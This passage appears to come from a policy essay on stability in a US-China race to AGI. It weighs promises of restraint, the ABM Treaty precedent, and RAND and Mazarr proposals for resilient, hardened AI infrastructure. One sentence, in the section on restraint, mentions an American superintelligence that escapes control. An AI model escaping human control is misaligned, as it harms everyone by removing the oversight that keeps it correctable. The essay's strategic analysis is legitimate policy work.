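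The most serious objection is that no promise can bind a state with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest largely accept this for the hardest case, but they answer that this case is unlikely, that several weak measures together may be enough, and that a promise has to last only until the rival catches up. They also think a dominant America would still lose something by breaking its word, because it would have to rule as a tyrant instead of prospering as an admired leader.

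The history of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty supports both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defences, which left each exposed to the other's missiles. The treaty survived five changes of American president. George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia was too weak to punish the United States for leaving. If China were a year behind, a promise that lasted thirty years would give it ample time to catch up. But if the American lead were permanent, a promise that lapses when the other side becomes weak would do little to protect China.

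Restraint would therefore make the most difference to leaders who were uncertain and close to attacking. It would have little effect on leaders who doubted that AGI was coming, since they had no plan to attack, or on leaders who were convinced that Washington meant to destroy them. It also does nothing to prevent accidents. Delaney notes that an American superintelligence that escaped control would be no better for China than American dominance.

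### Rideout: depending less on trust

A country can also lower what it stands to lose by becoming harder to hurt. Frelinger and Mueller of RAND recommend this for the United States in their "AGI Rideout" strategy, which draws on the steps that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever country gets AGI first, and it does not depend on winning the race or slowing it down.

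In a companion essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests dispersing, hiding and hardening the facilities that AI depends on, protecting power and water systems, and preparing society to keep working through disruption. He compares this to the nuclear forces that let each superpower strike back after any attack. He would also have the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI, but he expects little from pledges alone because the two countries trust each other so little.

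Resilience changes two parts of the earlier calculation. If a Chinese AGI could not black out American cities or find American submarines, American leaders would have less to lose from it. If American data centres could survive sabotage, a Chinese attack would be less likely to succeed. In the earlier example, a lower chance of success more than doubled China's threshold for attacking, and this effect did not depend on Beijing believing an American promise.

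China could protect itself in the same way, especially against the loss of its nuclear deterrent. More mobile launchers and quieter submarines would make it less likely that an American AGI could disarm China. To protect its rule against subversion, however, the Party would probably tighten censorship and watch its own officials more closely, which would hurt Chinese citizens.

The leading state could help its rival become more secure. In the 1960s American officials talked openly about the coded locks they were putting on nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would fit similar ones. An American company whose AI found flaws in widely used software could likewise publish the fixes, which would protect Chinese hospitals and power stations as well as American ones. American intelligence agencies might object, because they would lose some chances to spy.

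Protection can also frighten a rival. A missile shield that made American cities safer would make Chinese missiles less useful, and if China could not sabotage an American AI project, it could not stop the project. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) finds that even modest advantages in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge. A later RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action" includes tools for verifying agreements and sharing the benefits of AI, but its stated purpose, according to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), includes securing American "geopolitical advantage", a phrase Chinese officials would notice.

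Making American AI more resilient can also make it harder to reassure China. Mazarr wants to hide parts of the American AI system so that nobody can destroy it, while Patell and Guest's strongest guarantees would require China to know that no powerful system was hidden. The United States could disperse its data centres without hiding them, which would protect them less but allow inspectors to count them.

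Lack of time may be the larger problem. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, which would give governments years to prepare, but AI progress has sped up since he wrote in February 2026. Software fixes can spread within days, but a country needs years to build submarines or replace the equipment in its power grid.
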